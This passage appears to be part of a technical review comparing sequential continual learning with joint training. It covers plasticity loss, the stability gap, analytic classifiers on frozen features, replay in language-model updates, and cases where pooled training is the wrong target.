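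In linear regression, recursive least squares loses nothing by seeing the observations one at a time, because it records which directions the old data had determined. Saved copies of the parameters do not contain this record. In a deep network, the harm comes from combining separate training with a memory that omits what later features will need. Hess and colleagues call the effect a fundamental limitation of separate training, but their experiments establish it only for learners with such memories. The distinction may matter little in practice, since nobody knows a compact memory that would be enough for a deep network.

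When the chunks are random, no pattern is confined to one chunk, so joint training may help mostly because the network learns from more images at once. A pattern that looks useful by chance in 12,500 images is less likely to look useful in 50,000. The digit experiment is different because the network had to combine information from each task.

When each task has its own classes, a network may also fail to learn features that separate classes from different tasks. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) measured this on CIFAR-100 and found that the lack of such features explained part of the gap with joint training, but not most of it.

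### Warm starts and loss of plasticity

Incremental joint training has access to all the data so far, yet it can do worse than training from scratch. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10 until it converged, then continued on the whole dataset. It reached 74.4% accuracy on unseen images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the whole dataset from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the warm-started network reached 35.0% and the other 41.4%. Both networks had equally high training accuracy, so the warm start affected only generalisation. With logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck, warm-starting reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

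A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to do damage. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little relation to their starting weights. Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb, which multiplies all the weights by a factor below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. A warm-started network has already fitted the old examples, so new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident and evens out the gradients, while keeping much of what it has learned.

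The problem can grow over many rounds. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept all the old images in the training set, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. At first the network was more accurate than networks retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate. Many of its units had become almost permanently inactive. Continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, eliminated the loss of accuracy.

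In a separate test with thousands of two-class ImageNet problems, networks that had scored up to 88% on early problems eventually did about as well as a linear model, or worse. Most demonstrations of plasticity loss switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) instead blended each task into the next, for example by mixing examples from both in changing proportions. Plasticity then declined much less, so tests with abrupt switches may exaggerate the problem for data that change slowly.

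Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, and the time before this decline began was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.83. Doubling a model's size would therefore delay the decline by a factor of about 1.8. They also trained three smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too, so long joint training can also lead to plasticity loss.

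A warm start need not reduce accuracy, at least in image classification. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) kept all the old data and continued training existing networks. They used shrink and perturb, penalised distance from the original random weights, sampled the easiest and hardest old images less often and shortened the learning-rate schedule. Together, these changes matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computation, not counting the computation used to train the original network.

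### A temporary drop under the joint loss

Even a network that trains on all the old data can temporarily become much worse at old tasks. In Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, incremental joint training on three rotations of handwritten digits ended with an average accuracy of 97.5%, but the average minimum accuracy, which measures how low performance on the tasks falls during training, was 86.7%. On a CIFAR-100 problem with five tasks, the final accuracy was 52.4% and the average minimum was 42.9%. Researchers call this drop and recovery the stability gap. They overlooked it for a long time because they usually tested networks only after training on each task.

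The running example has the same kind of drop. A learner that has fitted observation 1 is at (1, 0). Suppose it now runs gradient descent on the sum of both squared errors with a step size of 0.1. The error on observation 1 is zero, so the first gradient comes from observation 2 alone and moves the weights to (1.4, 0.4). The squared error on observation 1 rises from 0 to 0.16 and reaches 0.37 after three steps. It then falls below 0.01 by step 30, as the weights approach the joint solution (1, 2). The joint loss has the right minimum, but gradient descent takes a poor route to it, since moving in a straight line from (1, 0) to (1, 2) would have kept observation 1 perfectly fitted.

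Deep networks probably have better routes to the joint solution too. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven point to earlier work in which a path of low loss on the old task connected the old solution to the joint one. To find such a path, they tried gradient projection, which alters any step that conflicts with the gradient on old examples. Applied to the full joint loss, it left the drop on the rotated digits almost unchanged and raised the final accuracy from 97.5% to 97.8%. On a class-incremental version of CIFAR-100, it reduced the final accuracy from 32.2% to 16.5%. Runs that made only one pass through the natural-image datasets showed no clear drop to begin with, so the drop also depends on how the network trains.

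The drop grows with the difference between tasks. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) first identified the drop and found that larger rotations between digit tasks lowered the average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%. The drop can also occur without a change in distribution. Lee and Storkey saw sudden drops at the start of random chunks of data, both with replay and in most of their runs without it.

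*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that a modified gradient descent consistently made the drop smaller but did not remove it. A smaller drop should help a system that has to make predictions while it trains, but it may not bring the final model closer to offline joint training, since the projection experiments found no consistent improvement in final accuracy.

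## Where have sequential learners matched joint training in practice?

Sequential learners have matched joint training mainly in settings that avoid part of the difficulty with deep networks. A classifier on frozen features can reproduce a joint fit of its last layer exactly from stored sums, because the features those sums describe never change. Developers of language models change the whole network, but they can often still sample the old training text and mix it with the new. The resulting models match a fully retrained network approximately, and only on average.

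### Adding classes to a frozen network

Analytic continual learning applies recursive least squares to the last layer of a network with frozen features. The labels are 0/1 class indicators, so each class has its own weight vector, and the model picks the class with the highest score. *ACIL* introduced this method in 2022.

The classes share one Gram matrix, and each class's vector b is the sum of the feature vectors of its examples. A class introduced by a new task has no earlier examples, so its b starts at zero and the learner only has to add a column of zeros to its weights.

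Suppose observation 1 of the running example, x = (1, 0), belongs to class A, and observation 2, x = (1, 1), belongs to a new class B. With λ = 1, the weights for class A after observation 1 are (0.5, 0). Observation 2 changes them to (0.4, −0.2) and gives class B the weights (0.2, 0.4). A joint ridge fit to both observations gives the same four weights. The classifier labels both observations correctly, since class A scores higher on observation 1 (0.4 to 0.2) and class B scores higher on observation 2 (0.6 to 0.2).

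The weights for class A changed without any new example of A because observation 2 is also a negative example for A. With its old weights, class A would have scored 0.5 on observation 2, close behind B. *SPARCL* describes this as an overlooked coupling, in which all classes share the same inverse matrix, so data for one class affect the weights of all the others. Accuracy on an old class can therefore fall as new classes arrive, both in the joint fit and in the sequential learner, which equals it at every stage.

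*GACL* (2024) extends the method to streams in which old classes return alongside new ones, in any proportion. It splits the label matrix of a new task into columns for the classes already seen and columns for the new ones. If X holds the task's features and P is the updated inverse matrix, the weights become

seen classes: W − P XᵀX W + P XᵀY_seen
new classes: P XᵀY_new

If no old class returns, Y_seen is zero and only the correction to W remains, as for class A in the example. The result equals a joint ridge fit no matter how the stream mixes its classes.

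The recursive learner matches the joint fit even when some of the labels are wrong. *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) applies the recursion to recordings that can contain several sounds at once. If a new recording has no annotation for an old sound class, that class is labeled 0. When the sound is present anyway, the recursive learner and the joint fit both learn from the same wrong label.

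### Wider features and their memory cost

RanPAC (McDonnell and colleagues, 2023) applied the recursion to large pretrained networks. It first multiplies each feature vector by a fixed random matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a much longer vector. A linear boundary in the longer vector corresponds to a curved one in the original features, so the last layer can separate classes it previously could not. Because the random matrix never changes, the recursion remains exact. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (Voss, Hale and colleagues, 2026) reports that RanPAC's results rival those of complex methods that train prompts for the network.

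With 10,000 features and 100 classes, the expansion needs 385.3 MiB of memory, of which the class vectors take only 3.8 MiB and the Gram matrix takes the rest. Voss and colleagues store the diagonal of the Gram matrix exactly and approximate the rest with 840 vectors. This reduced the total to 35.9 MiB, and accuracy stayed within 0.09 points of the full matrix's accuracy on five image benchmarks.

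The compressed learner no longer matches a joint ridge fit exactly, but it outperformed an exact learner with the same amount of memory in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 2.19 points. With 16 to 80 MiB, an exact learner has room for only about 2,000 to 4,500 features for 100 classes. Compression makes room for more features, and approximating a good joint fit on those can work better than exactly matching a poorer fit on fewer.

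Choosing λ is another difficulty, because a sequential learner can tune it only on the current task, while someone with all the data could use every task. Voss and colleagues show how the choice can go wrong when the memory is compressed. If the learner tunes λ on a part of the first task small enough for the memory to hold exactly, a tiny λ may look harmless. When it then refits on the whole task, the compression discards some directions, and the parts of the class vectors in those directions are divided by λ when they enter the weights. Voss and colleagues therefore compress the tuning data by the same proportion, so that the damage shows before the learner chooses λ.

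### Which joint model do these classifiers equal?

In this literature, "identical to joint training" means identical to a joint ridge fit with the same λ on the same features, not to joint fine-tuning of the network. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) presents the choice between freezing and updating the network as a dilemma, because a frozen network cannot adapt to new tasks and updating it makes the stored history useless.

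How much the restriction hurts performance depends on where the features come from. *AL-GNN* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the articles in a citation network. It trains an encoder on half of the classes, rather than starting from a general pretrained network, then freezes the encoder and adds the remaining classes one at a time. The final classifier equals a joint fit on the encoder's features, but the encoder never learned from the labels of the later classes. Training it on all the classes might have produced better features, since Hess and colleagues found that image networks learn better features when trained on all their data together.

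In a language model, the equality with joint training may cover only a small component. In *Analytic Subspace Routing*, Tong, Pan and colleagues (2025) train a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each task and use a router to choose an adapter for each text. The router averages features from the model's frozen lower layers, expands them at random and predicts the task by ridge regression. Updating the router recursively gives the same result as training it jointly. But the adapters, which produce the answers, each train on a single task, so the theorem does not show that the whole system matches a language model fine-tuned on all the tasks together.

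### Kernel discriminant analysis against full fine-tuning

Momeni and Liu make the harder comparison of a classifier on frozen features with a whole network fine-tuned on all the classes. Their main evidence comes from kernel linear discriminant analysis (KLDA), which they introduced with Sahisnu Mazumder in 2025.

Ordinary linear discriminant analysis needs only the class means μₘ and the shared covariance matrix S. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and the classes are equally common, the score of class m is

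xᵀS⁻¹μₘ − ½ μₘᵀS⁻¹μₘ

The learner can compute these quantities from the same sums as ridge regression if it also counts the examples in each class. Dividing the vector b for class m by the class count nₘ gives the class mean μₘ. Subtracting nₘμₘμₘᵀ for every class from the Gram matrix, then dividing by the total number of examples, gives the covariance.

KLDA applies the same analysis to random Fourier features, which are cosines of random projections of x. The inner products of these features approximate a kernel, here the radial basis function. Using the kernel itself would require keeping the past examples, as in kernel ridge regression. The number of random features is fixed in advance, so the learner can accumulate the means and the covariance as before.

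The first comparison uses BART-base, a language model, on three datasets of user requests (CLINC, Banking and HWU) and one of Wikipedia articles (DBpedia). KLDA-E is an ensemble of KLDA classifiers. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Dataset | Joint fine-tuning | KLDA | KLDA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC, 150 classes | 95.33 | 95.90 | 96.62 |
| Banking, 77 classes | 91.36 | 92.23 | 93.03 |
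| DBpedia, 70 classes | 94.83 | 94.13 | 94.53 |
| HWU, 64 classes | 88.60 | 87.27 | 89.78 |

These results are very good for a learner that stores no examples. On CLINC, sequential fine-tuning reached 42.1%. The best method that trained the network in sequence generates its own replay data, and it reached 76.4%.

Momeni and Liu conclude that continual learning has reached the upper bound and is ready for real applications. KLDA-E beats joint fine-tuning or comes within a point of it on all four text datasets, but KLDA-E is an ensemble and the fine-tuned model is a single network. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks might have been more accurate too. A single KLDA classifier beat joint fine-tuning on two of the four datasets and was 0.15 points behind on average.

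KLDA-E's lead over joint fine-tuning also disappeared with larger language networks. Averaged over the four datasets, KLDA-E was 0.96 points ahead with BART-base and 0.10 ahead with T5-3B, but 0.14 behind with Mistral-7B. These results are still close, but KLDA-E clearly won on CLINC only with BART-base, the smallest network. With the other two, it was 0.8 and 0.5 points behind on that dataset.

For images, the networks were two sizes of DINOv2, which is pretrained without labels. Momeni and Liu prefer such networks because a network pretrained with labels may already have learned some of the classes that are supposed to be new to the continual learner.

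| Dataset | Small: joint | Small: KLDA-E | Base: joint | Base: KLDA-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.02 | 97.00 | 98.54 | 98.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.52 | 84.21 | 90.30 | 88.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 81.30 | 78.67 | 86.43 | 83.18 |
| Stanford Cars | 81.88 | 81.94 | 87.47 | 87.45 |

KLDA-E matches joint fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and the cars dataset but not on the other two. Momeni and Liu suggest that vision networks may not yet offer features as robust as those of language networks. If so, a better network should narrow the gap, but on Tiny ImageNet the gap widened. With the small network, KLDA-E made 14% more errors than joint fine-tuning, and with the larger one it made 24% more. Fine-tuning evidently improved more with the better network than KLDA-E did with its frozen features.

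Where KLDA-E is more accurate than joint fine-tuning, as on CLINC with BART-base, the accuracy of joint fine-tuning was not an upper bound on what can be achieved with the pooled data. Someone with all the data could also have run KLDA.

Momeni and Liu also offer a theoretical argument, which starts by writing the probability of a class as the probability of its task times the probability of the class given that task. KLDA treats each class as its own task, so the second factor equals 1. All the difficulty is then in estimating the first factor, which requires separating every class from every other and is possible only with good features. They accept that some domains may lack such features. For those, they recommend fine-tuning the network on a large body of data from the domain before continual learning begins, which is a form of joint training on that domain.

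### Updating a language model with replay

When training changes the whole network, no compact summary of the old data stays valid, so developers of language models approximate the joint loss by sampling. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes mixing old and new text as a way to approximate that loss with little compute. Developers can measure how good the approximation is by training another model from scratch on all the text, but few groups can afford to.

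In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) matched joint training using sequentially trained models of 405 million and about 10 billion parameters. The models first trained on 300 billion tokens (word pieces) of the Pile, a mainly English collection. They then trained on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

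Their recipe combines a learning-rate schedule with replay. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, at which a model adapts slowly to new text. They therefore raise the rate back to its original maximum at the start of the update ("re-warming") and lower it again by the end ("re-decaying"). This speeds up both learning and forgetting, so they add replay to reduce the forgetting. With 5% replay, one token in twenty comes from the old data instead of the new, so the amount of computation stays the same.

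The table gives the loss on held-out text, which is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the next token.

| Model and data | Training | Old text | New text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, Pile then SlimPajama | No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405M, Pile then German | No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
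| | 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10B, Pile then SlimPajama | No replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With 5% replay on the English data and 25% on the German, the updated model's average loss is within 0.02 of the retrained model's. But in all three cases the updated model is better than the retrained one on new text and worse on old text. At 10 billion parameters, the updated model's loss on the Pile is 0.07 higher, so its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 7% higher.

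Forgetting accounts for only 0.04 of that 0.07, measured from the original model's loss of 1.75 on the Pile. The other 0.03 is a shortfall in learning, because the retrained model did better on the Pile than the model trained on the Pile alone, and the updated model did not.

More replay can remove the deficit on old text. With half the tokens coming from the Pile, the German model slightly outperformed the retrained one on both languages, despite training on only half as much German. So retraining was not a strict upper bound here either. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may partly reflect chance.

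The two models' benchmark scores were also close, except on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Over 13 tests, the 10-billion-parameter model with 5% replay averaged 47.7 and the retrained model 48.0. On MMLU, they scored 28.8% and 37.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the updated model did only slightly better than chance. On the other 12 tests, it was 0.4 points ahead on average. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data caused the MMLU gap. They point to later work by Glorioso and colleagues, who used the same techniques with 60% replay and improved their model's MMLU score.

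The update processed 300 billion tokens, while retraining processed 600 billion. For German, the update processed 200 billion and retraining 500 billion. This saving assumes that the old model already exists, since its original training accounts for the difference. The saving grows with the number of updates. If data arrive in ten equal portions, retraining after each one processes 55 portions in total, while updating processes ten, including the replayed text.

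The recipe gave poor results when Ibrahim and colleagues split SlimPajama by source and trained on one source after another, so each update should itself contain a broad mixture. Re-warming itself also does some harm, since the loss on the Pile rose temporarily by 0.1 even when the model continued to train on the Pile. They propose instead holding the learning rate constant across updates and lowering it only to produce a finished model. On three random portions of SlimPajama, this worked about as well as repeated re-warming, but they did not test it on data that change.

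### Monthly updates over eleven years

Ibrahim and colleagues mostly studied a single update, while Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied 113 in *TiC-LM*. They divided text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 portions by month of collection, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then divided the rest of the training budget evenly among the other months.

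The baselines are seven models, roughly one for every two years, each trained from scratch on all the months of data available at the time. The table gives the difference in loss from the last of these models, averaged over the whole period; lower is better.

| Training | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
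| Updates with 50% replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Updates with 50% replay | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

In both replay runs, the peak learning rate also fell from month to month. With 440 billion tokens, this method performs about as well as the retrained series on earlier months and better on current and later ones, using 2.6 times less computation. Part of its advantage on current text comes from having newer training data, because the latest retrained model can be almost two years out of date.

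Updating a model instead of retraining it reduces total training only for a developer who needs an up-to-date model throughout the period. Someone who needed just one model, in July 2024, would have used fewer tokens by training it from scratch, because the last retrained model used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the successful sequence of updates. When the updates were limited to 220 billion tokens in total, the updated models performed worse than the retrained ones.

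Some findings differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. The best peak learning rate for a monthly update was about 30 times lower than in the initial training, probably because these updates are smaller and more frequent. Giving every past month an equal share of the tokens also worked badly, because the newest month receives less than 1% of them by the end. Li and Hoiem's distillation method left all three losses unchanged to three decimal places.

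Results varied by subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, an old software library, where much of the useful text is old. Even so, every sequence of updates did worse than retraining on NumPy. Replay hurt with the documentation of PyTorch, a newer library, because much of the replayed text predated its release, and updates without replay did better than retraining.

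On 22 general language tests, the last retrained model scored 50.6 and the best updated model scored 50.1. The combination that did best on web text scored 49.3. As a control, Li and colleagues took the model from May 2013 and trained it on all the remaining months at once. It scored 49.9, so starting with a single month of data may explain much of the gap between the updated and retrained models.

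### Newer evidence from language models

*Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey, still presents re-warming with a small amount of replay as the example of a simple recipe that scales. Two other 2026 studies report little forgetting in realistic updates, but they compare the updated model with the original, not with a model retrained on all the data.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with web text collected after their original training data. On questions about the news, scored from 0 to 1, the models' average rose by 0.043 for events after the original cutoff and by 0.027 for earlier ones. Each model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

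They attribute the improvement on earlier events mainly to hidden replay. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl had never appeared in an earlier one, so the new data contained many old pages. An update with entirely new text could cause more forgetting.

A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, the updated Llama-3.1-8B got 8.2% right that the original had got wrong, and 8.5% wrong that the original had got right. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing, which changes answers in both directions.

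Developers outside the original laboratory often have no access to the old training text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) replace it with text sampled from the current model before an update, and during the update they penalise changes in the model's predictions on that text. In a model with 205 million parameters that learned from mathematical text, this prevented forgetting about as well as replaying the real data.

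The method also worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model produced passages that resembled its pretraining data when given only the start-of-text marker, and applying the penalty to these passages almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on another model's training data. But ordinary training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn another kind of text as well.

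Marek and colleagues also found a limit that replay cannot remove. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then taught it Spanish. However strongly they penalised changes to the model, it improved in Spanish only by getting worse in English. A similar model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. Joint training would not have solved the problem for the 6-million-parameter model either. When they trained it on mixtures of the two languages until it stopped improving, no mixture gave a low loss on both.

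## When is joint training the wrong standard?

A joint model can only be as good as a single set of parameters allows, as Marek and colleagues found with their smallest language model. A particular joint training run may not reach even that level, so a sequential learner can sometimes beat it. If the world changes, even an exact best fit to all past data may be the wrong target.

### Joint runs that lose to sequential ones

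In *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022) describe a setting in which sequential training usually outperformed joint training. They used Barlow Twins, which matches a network's features for two altered versions of an image. The tasks used the same images and differed only in the type of alteration. For the CIFAR photographs, the five types were cropping, flipping, colour jitter, added noise and conversion to greyscale.

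The sequential learner trained on one type at a time, using the distillation method CaSSLe to limit forgetting. The joint learner trained on all five types for the same total number of epochs. Wu and colleagues tested each network's features with a linear probe for object recognition. The sequential learner was more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five task orders on each of three datasets. The differences were at most 0.12 points on handwritten digits and larger on the photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

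| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping only | 53.60 | 28.59 |
| All five types, joint | 50.55 | 25.76 |
| All five types, sequential (worst to best order) | 52.24 to 60.90 | 26.47 to 33.77 |
| Joint, without greyscale | 59.57 | 33.98 |

Greyscale conversion accounts for much of the result. Adding it to the other four types lowered the joint model's accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. Someone with access to all the tasks could have noticed the drop and left greyscale out. The joint model would then have beaten every sequential run on CIFAR-100 and all but one on CIFAR-10.

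The setting is also unusual because both learners trained to match features but were tested on object recognition. The joint network may therefore have had the lower loss on the five tasks and still scored worse. Wu and colleagues describe the tasks as naturally adversarial to one another, and acknowledge that joint training does better on most standard benchmarks.

Conflicts between tasks also arise in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own actions or answers. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten manipulation tasks in sequence, then repeated the sequence. Multi-task learning, which trains on all the tasks together, scored below PackNet, a sequential method that reserves part of the network for each task. One possible reason is that a multi-task learner has to balance rewards that differ in scale between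 tasks.

Results for language models are more mixed. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from each of several domains. When trained on mathematics and then science, the model scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, better overall than with mixed training. The reverse order gave 78% and 25%. With three domains, however, mixed training had the highest average.

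| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The table shows the best and worst sequences that Yang and colleagues found. A developer who didn't know the right order in advance would risk losing far more than they could gain from the best one.

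Other studies find that joint training on mixed data falls short of separate models, which makes separate models the more demanding standard. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports clear gaps in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares sequential and mixed training over the same number of optimisation steps. Mixed training generally did better than sequential training on chat and worse on mathematics, but it consistently trailed the best single-domain models, and changing the proportions of the mixture did not fix this.

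The order of training can matter even for a learner that replays old examples. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) proves that replaying old tasks one after another can lead to less forgetting and lower error than mixing old examples into the training on a new task. It proves this for tasks that are very different, for example when their true parameter vectors are all perpendicular to one another.

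### Estimating something that drifts

Drift gives a reason to doubt the pooled optimum itself as a target, which none of these results does. A simple estimation problem shows why. Suppose a learner has to estimate the mean of a quantity, and the mean rises by v from each task to the next. There are five tasks with 25 samples each, and the noise has variance 1.

The average of the latest task's samples has an expected squared error of 1/25 = 0.04. Pooling all 125 samples reduces the error from noise to 1/125 = 0.008. But the five means lie 0, v, 2v, 3v and 4v below the latest one, so the pooled average is too low by 2v on average. Its expected squared error is therefore

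0.008 + (2v)² = 0.008 + 4v²

Pooling is worse than using the latest task alone once 4v² exceeds 0.032, or v exceeds about 0.09, which is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of a single sample. If the learner will be tested on the next task instead, the pooled average is too low by 3v and the latest task's average by v, so pooling is worse once v exceeds about 0.06.

A learner can also pool only the last few tasks. With a window of k tasks, the error is 1/(25k) + ((k − 1)v/2)².

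| Tasks pooled | v = 0 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | **0.040** |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.021 | **0.023** | **0.030** | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.010 | **0.016** | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.213 |
| 5 | **0.008** | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.168 | 0.368 |

Bold marks the lowest error in each column, before rounding. The usual measure of the gap to joint training would be misleading here. At v = 0.1, a learner that returns the latest task's average has an expected excess loss of 0.072 per observation on the pooled data, but it estimates the current mean better than the joint solution does.

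In practice v is unknown. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that with only one sample from each distribution, a learner cannot estimate the error from drift directly. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) instead compares the average over each window with the averages over shorter ones, subtracts the difference that noise could explain, and treats the rest as bias from drift. It then chooses a window by weighing this bias against the noise. If the distribution has recently been stable, the result is nearly as good as if the learner had known for how long. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) achieves optimal error rates without an explicit window by separating changes on different time scales and filtering out the noise.

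A better model may be able to use old data despite drift. In the example, a straight line through time could be fitted to all 125 samples by least squares. The line's value at the latest task has an expected squared error of 0.024, whatever the value of v. That is always better than using the latest task alone, and better than any window at v = 0.2. Recursive least squares could compute the same line one observation at a time. The line works only if the drift is steady, but it shows that the pooled average failed because its model did not include time.

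### One model or one starting point?

A pooled model can also fail because it ignores which task an example came from. Finn and colleagues give the example of a family of sine curves, each a separate regression task. A single model fitted to all the curves would predict zero everywhere. In another example, a learner has seen digits on several background colours and then sees a 7 on a new colour. From the pooled data alone, it might conclude that every digit on that colour is a 7.

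They therefore let the model take a few gradient steps on each task before the test, and look for the parameters that do best after this adaptation. These parameters can differ from the joint solution, even for quadratic losses. Suppose task 1 has the loss w² and task 2 has the loss 0.2(w − 2)². The joint solution is w = 0.33. One gradient step of size 0.25 halves the distance to task 1's optimum but shortens the distance to task 2's by only a tenth. The best starting point is therefore closer to task 2's optimum, at w = 0.79. Starting there gives a total loss of 0.39 after adaptation, compared with 0.48 when starting from the joint solution.

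In one experiment, Finn and colleagues created 56 tasks from handwritten digits by varying the background colour, size and rotation. Joint training on all the data did worse than joint training followed by fine-tuning on the current task, and their method did better than both. Their method was also the best at estimating the position and orientation of objects, but there fine-tuning the joint model did not help and sometimes hurt. Their learner keeps all past data, so its advantage comes from a different objective, not from forgetting.

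### Average lifelong error

*To Retain or to Adapt?*, by Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, makes the most general case against joint training as a target. It scores a learner by its average lifelong error, which is the expected error on the next observation, averaged over the learner's whole life. Like regret, this measure uses the predictions made during learning, but it does not subtract the loss of a fixed model.

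They compare two learners. The joint learner keeps its parameters from task to task and trains on a mixture of all the data so far, so it is a form of incremental joint training. The separate learner resets its parameters at the start of each task and trains on that task alone. The benefit of joint training is the separate learner's average error minus the joint learner's, and it splits exactly into two parts:

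benefit = −I + (δ_separate − δ_joint)

The stationary part involves I, which they call instability: the joint learner's error on the current task minus the separate learner's, after both have converged. Each δ is a learner's average extra error while it is still converging, so the bracket measures how much faster the joint learner converges.

If instability is positive, joint training has a temporary advantage and a permanent disadvantage. The advantage matters less the longer a task lasts, so the separate learner has lower total error on tasks longer than a critical duration. Suppose starting from scratch adds a total of 60 units of error per task, the joint learner's start adds 10, and instability is 0.01 per step. The critical duration is then (60 − 10)/0.01 = 5,000 steps. If instability is zero or negative, the formula gives no such limit.

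For quadratic losses, Lanzillotta and colleagues relate these quantities to the growth rate, which is how quickly the tasks' solutions move away from the origin. The squared distance may stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of tasks k, as in a random walk, or grow as k² under steady drift. Instability grows at the same rate because the joint solution averages ever more distant tasks. The separate learner's penalty for starting again also grows at this rate, but is divided by the task duration.

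A random walk illustrates the balance. Let s² be the expected squared length of each move, and suppose the loss is half the squared distance to the current solution. After many tasks:

- The joint solution is at an expected squared distance of about s²k/3 from the current one, which costs s²k/6 at every step.
- The separate learner starts at a squared distance of about s²k. With a small step size η, its total extra error before it converges is about s²k/(4η).

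The two learners perform equally well when a task lasts 1.5/η steps, or 150 steps for η = 0.01, which agrees with the paper's formula. The size of the moves doesn't affect this length, because larger moves hurt both learners equally.

Resetting to the origin makes the separate learner easier to beat. A learner that kept its converged parameters from the previous task would start at a squared distance of only s². After 100 tasks, its penalty for adapting would be about a hundredth of the separate learner's. Lanzillotta and colleagues note that this variant has the same error after convergence as the separate learner, but they leave testing it on their benchmarks to future work.

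### Photographs, unrelated datasets and robots

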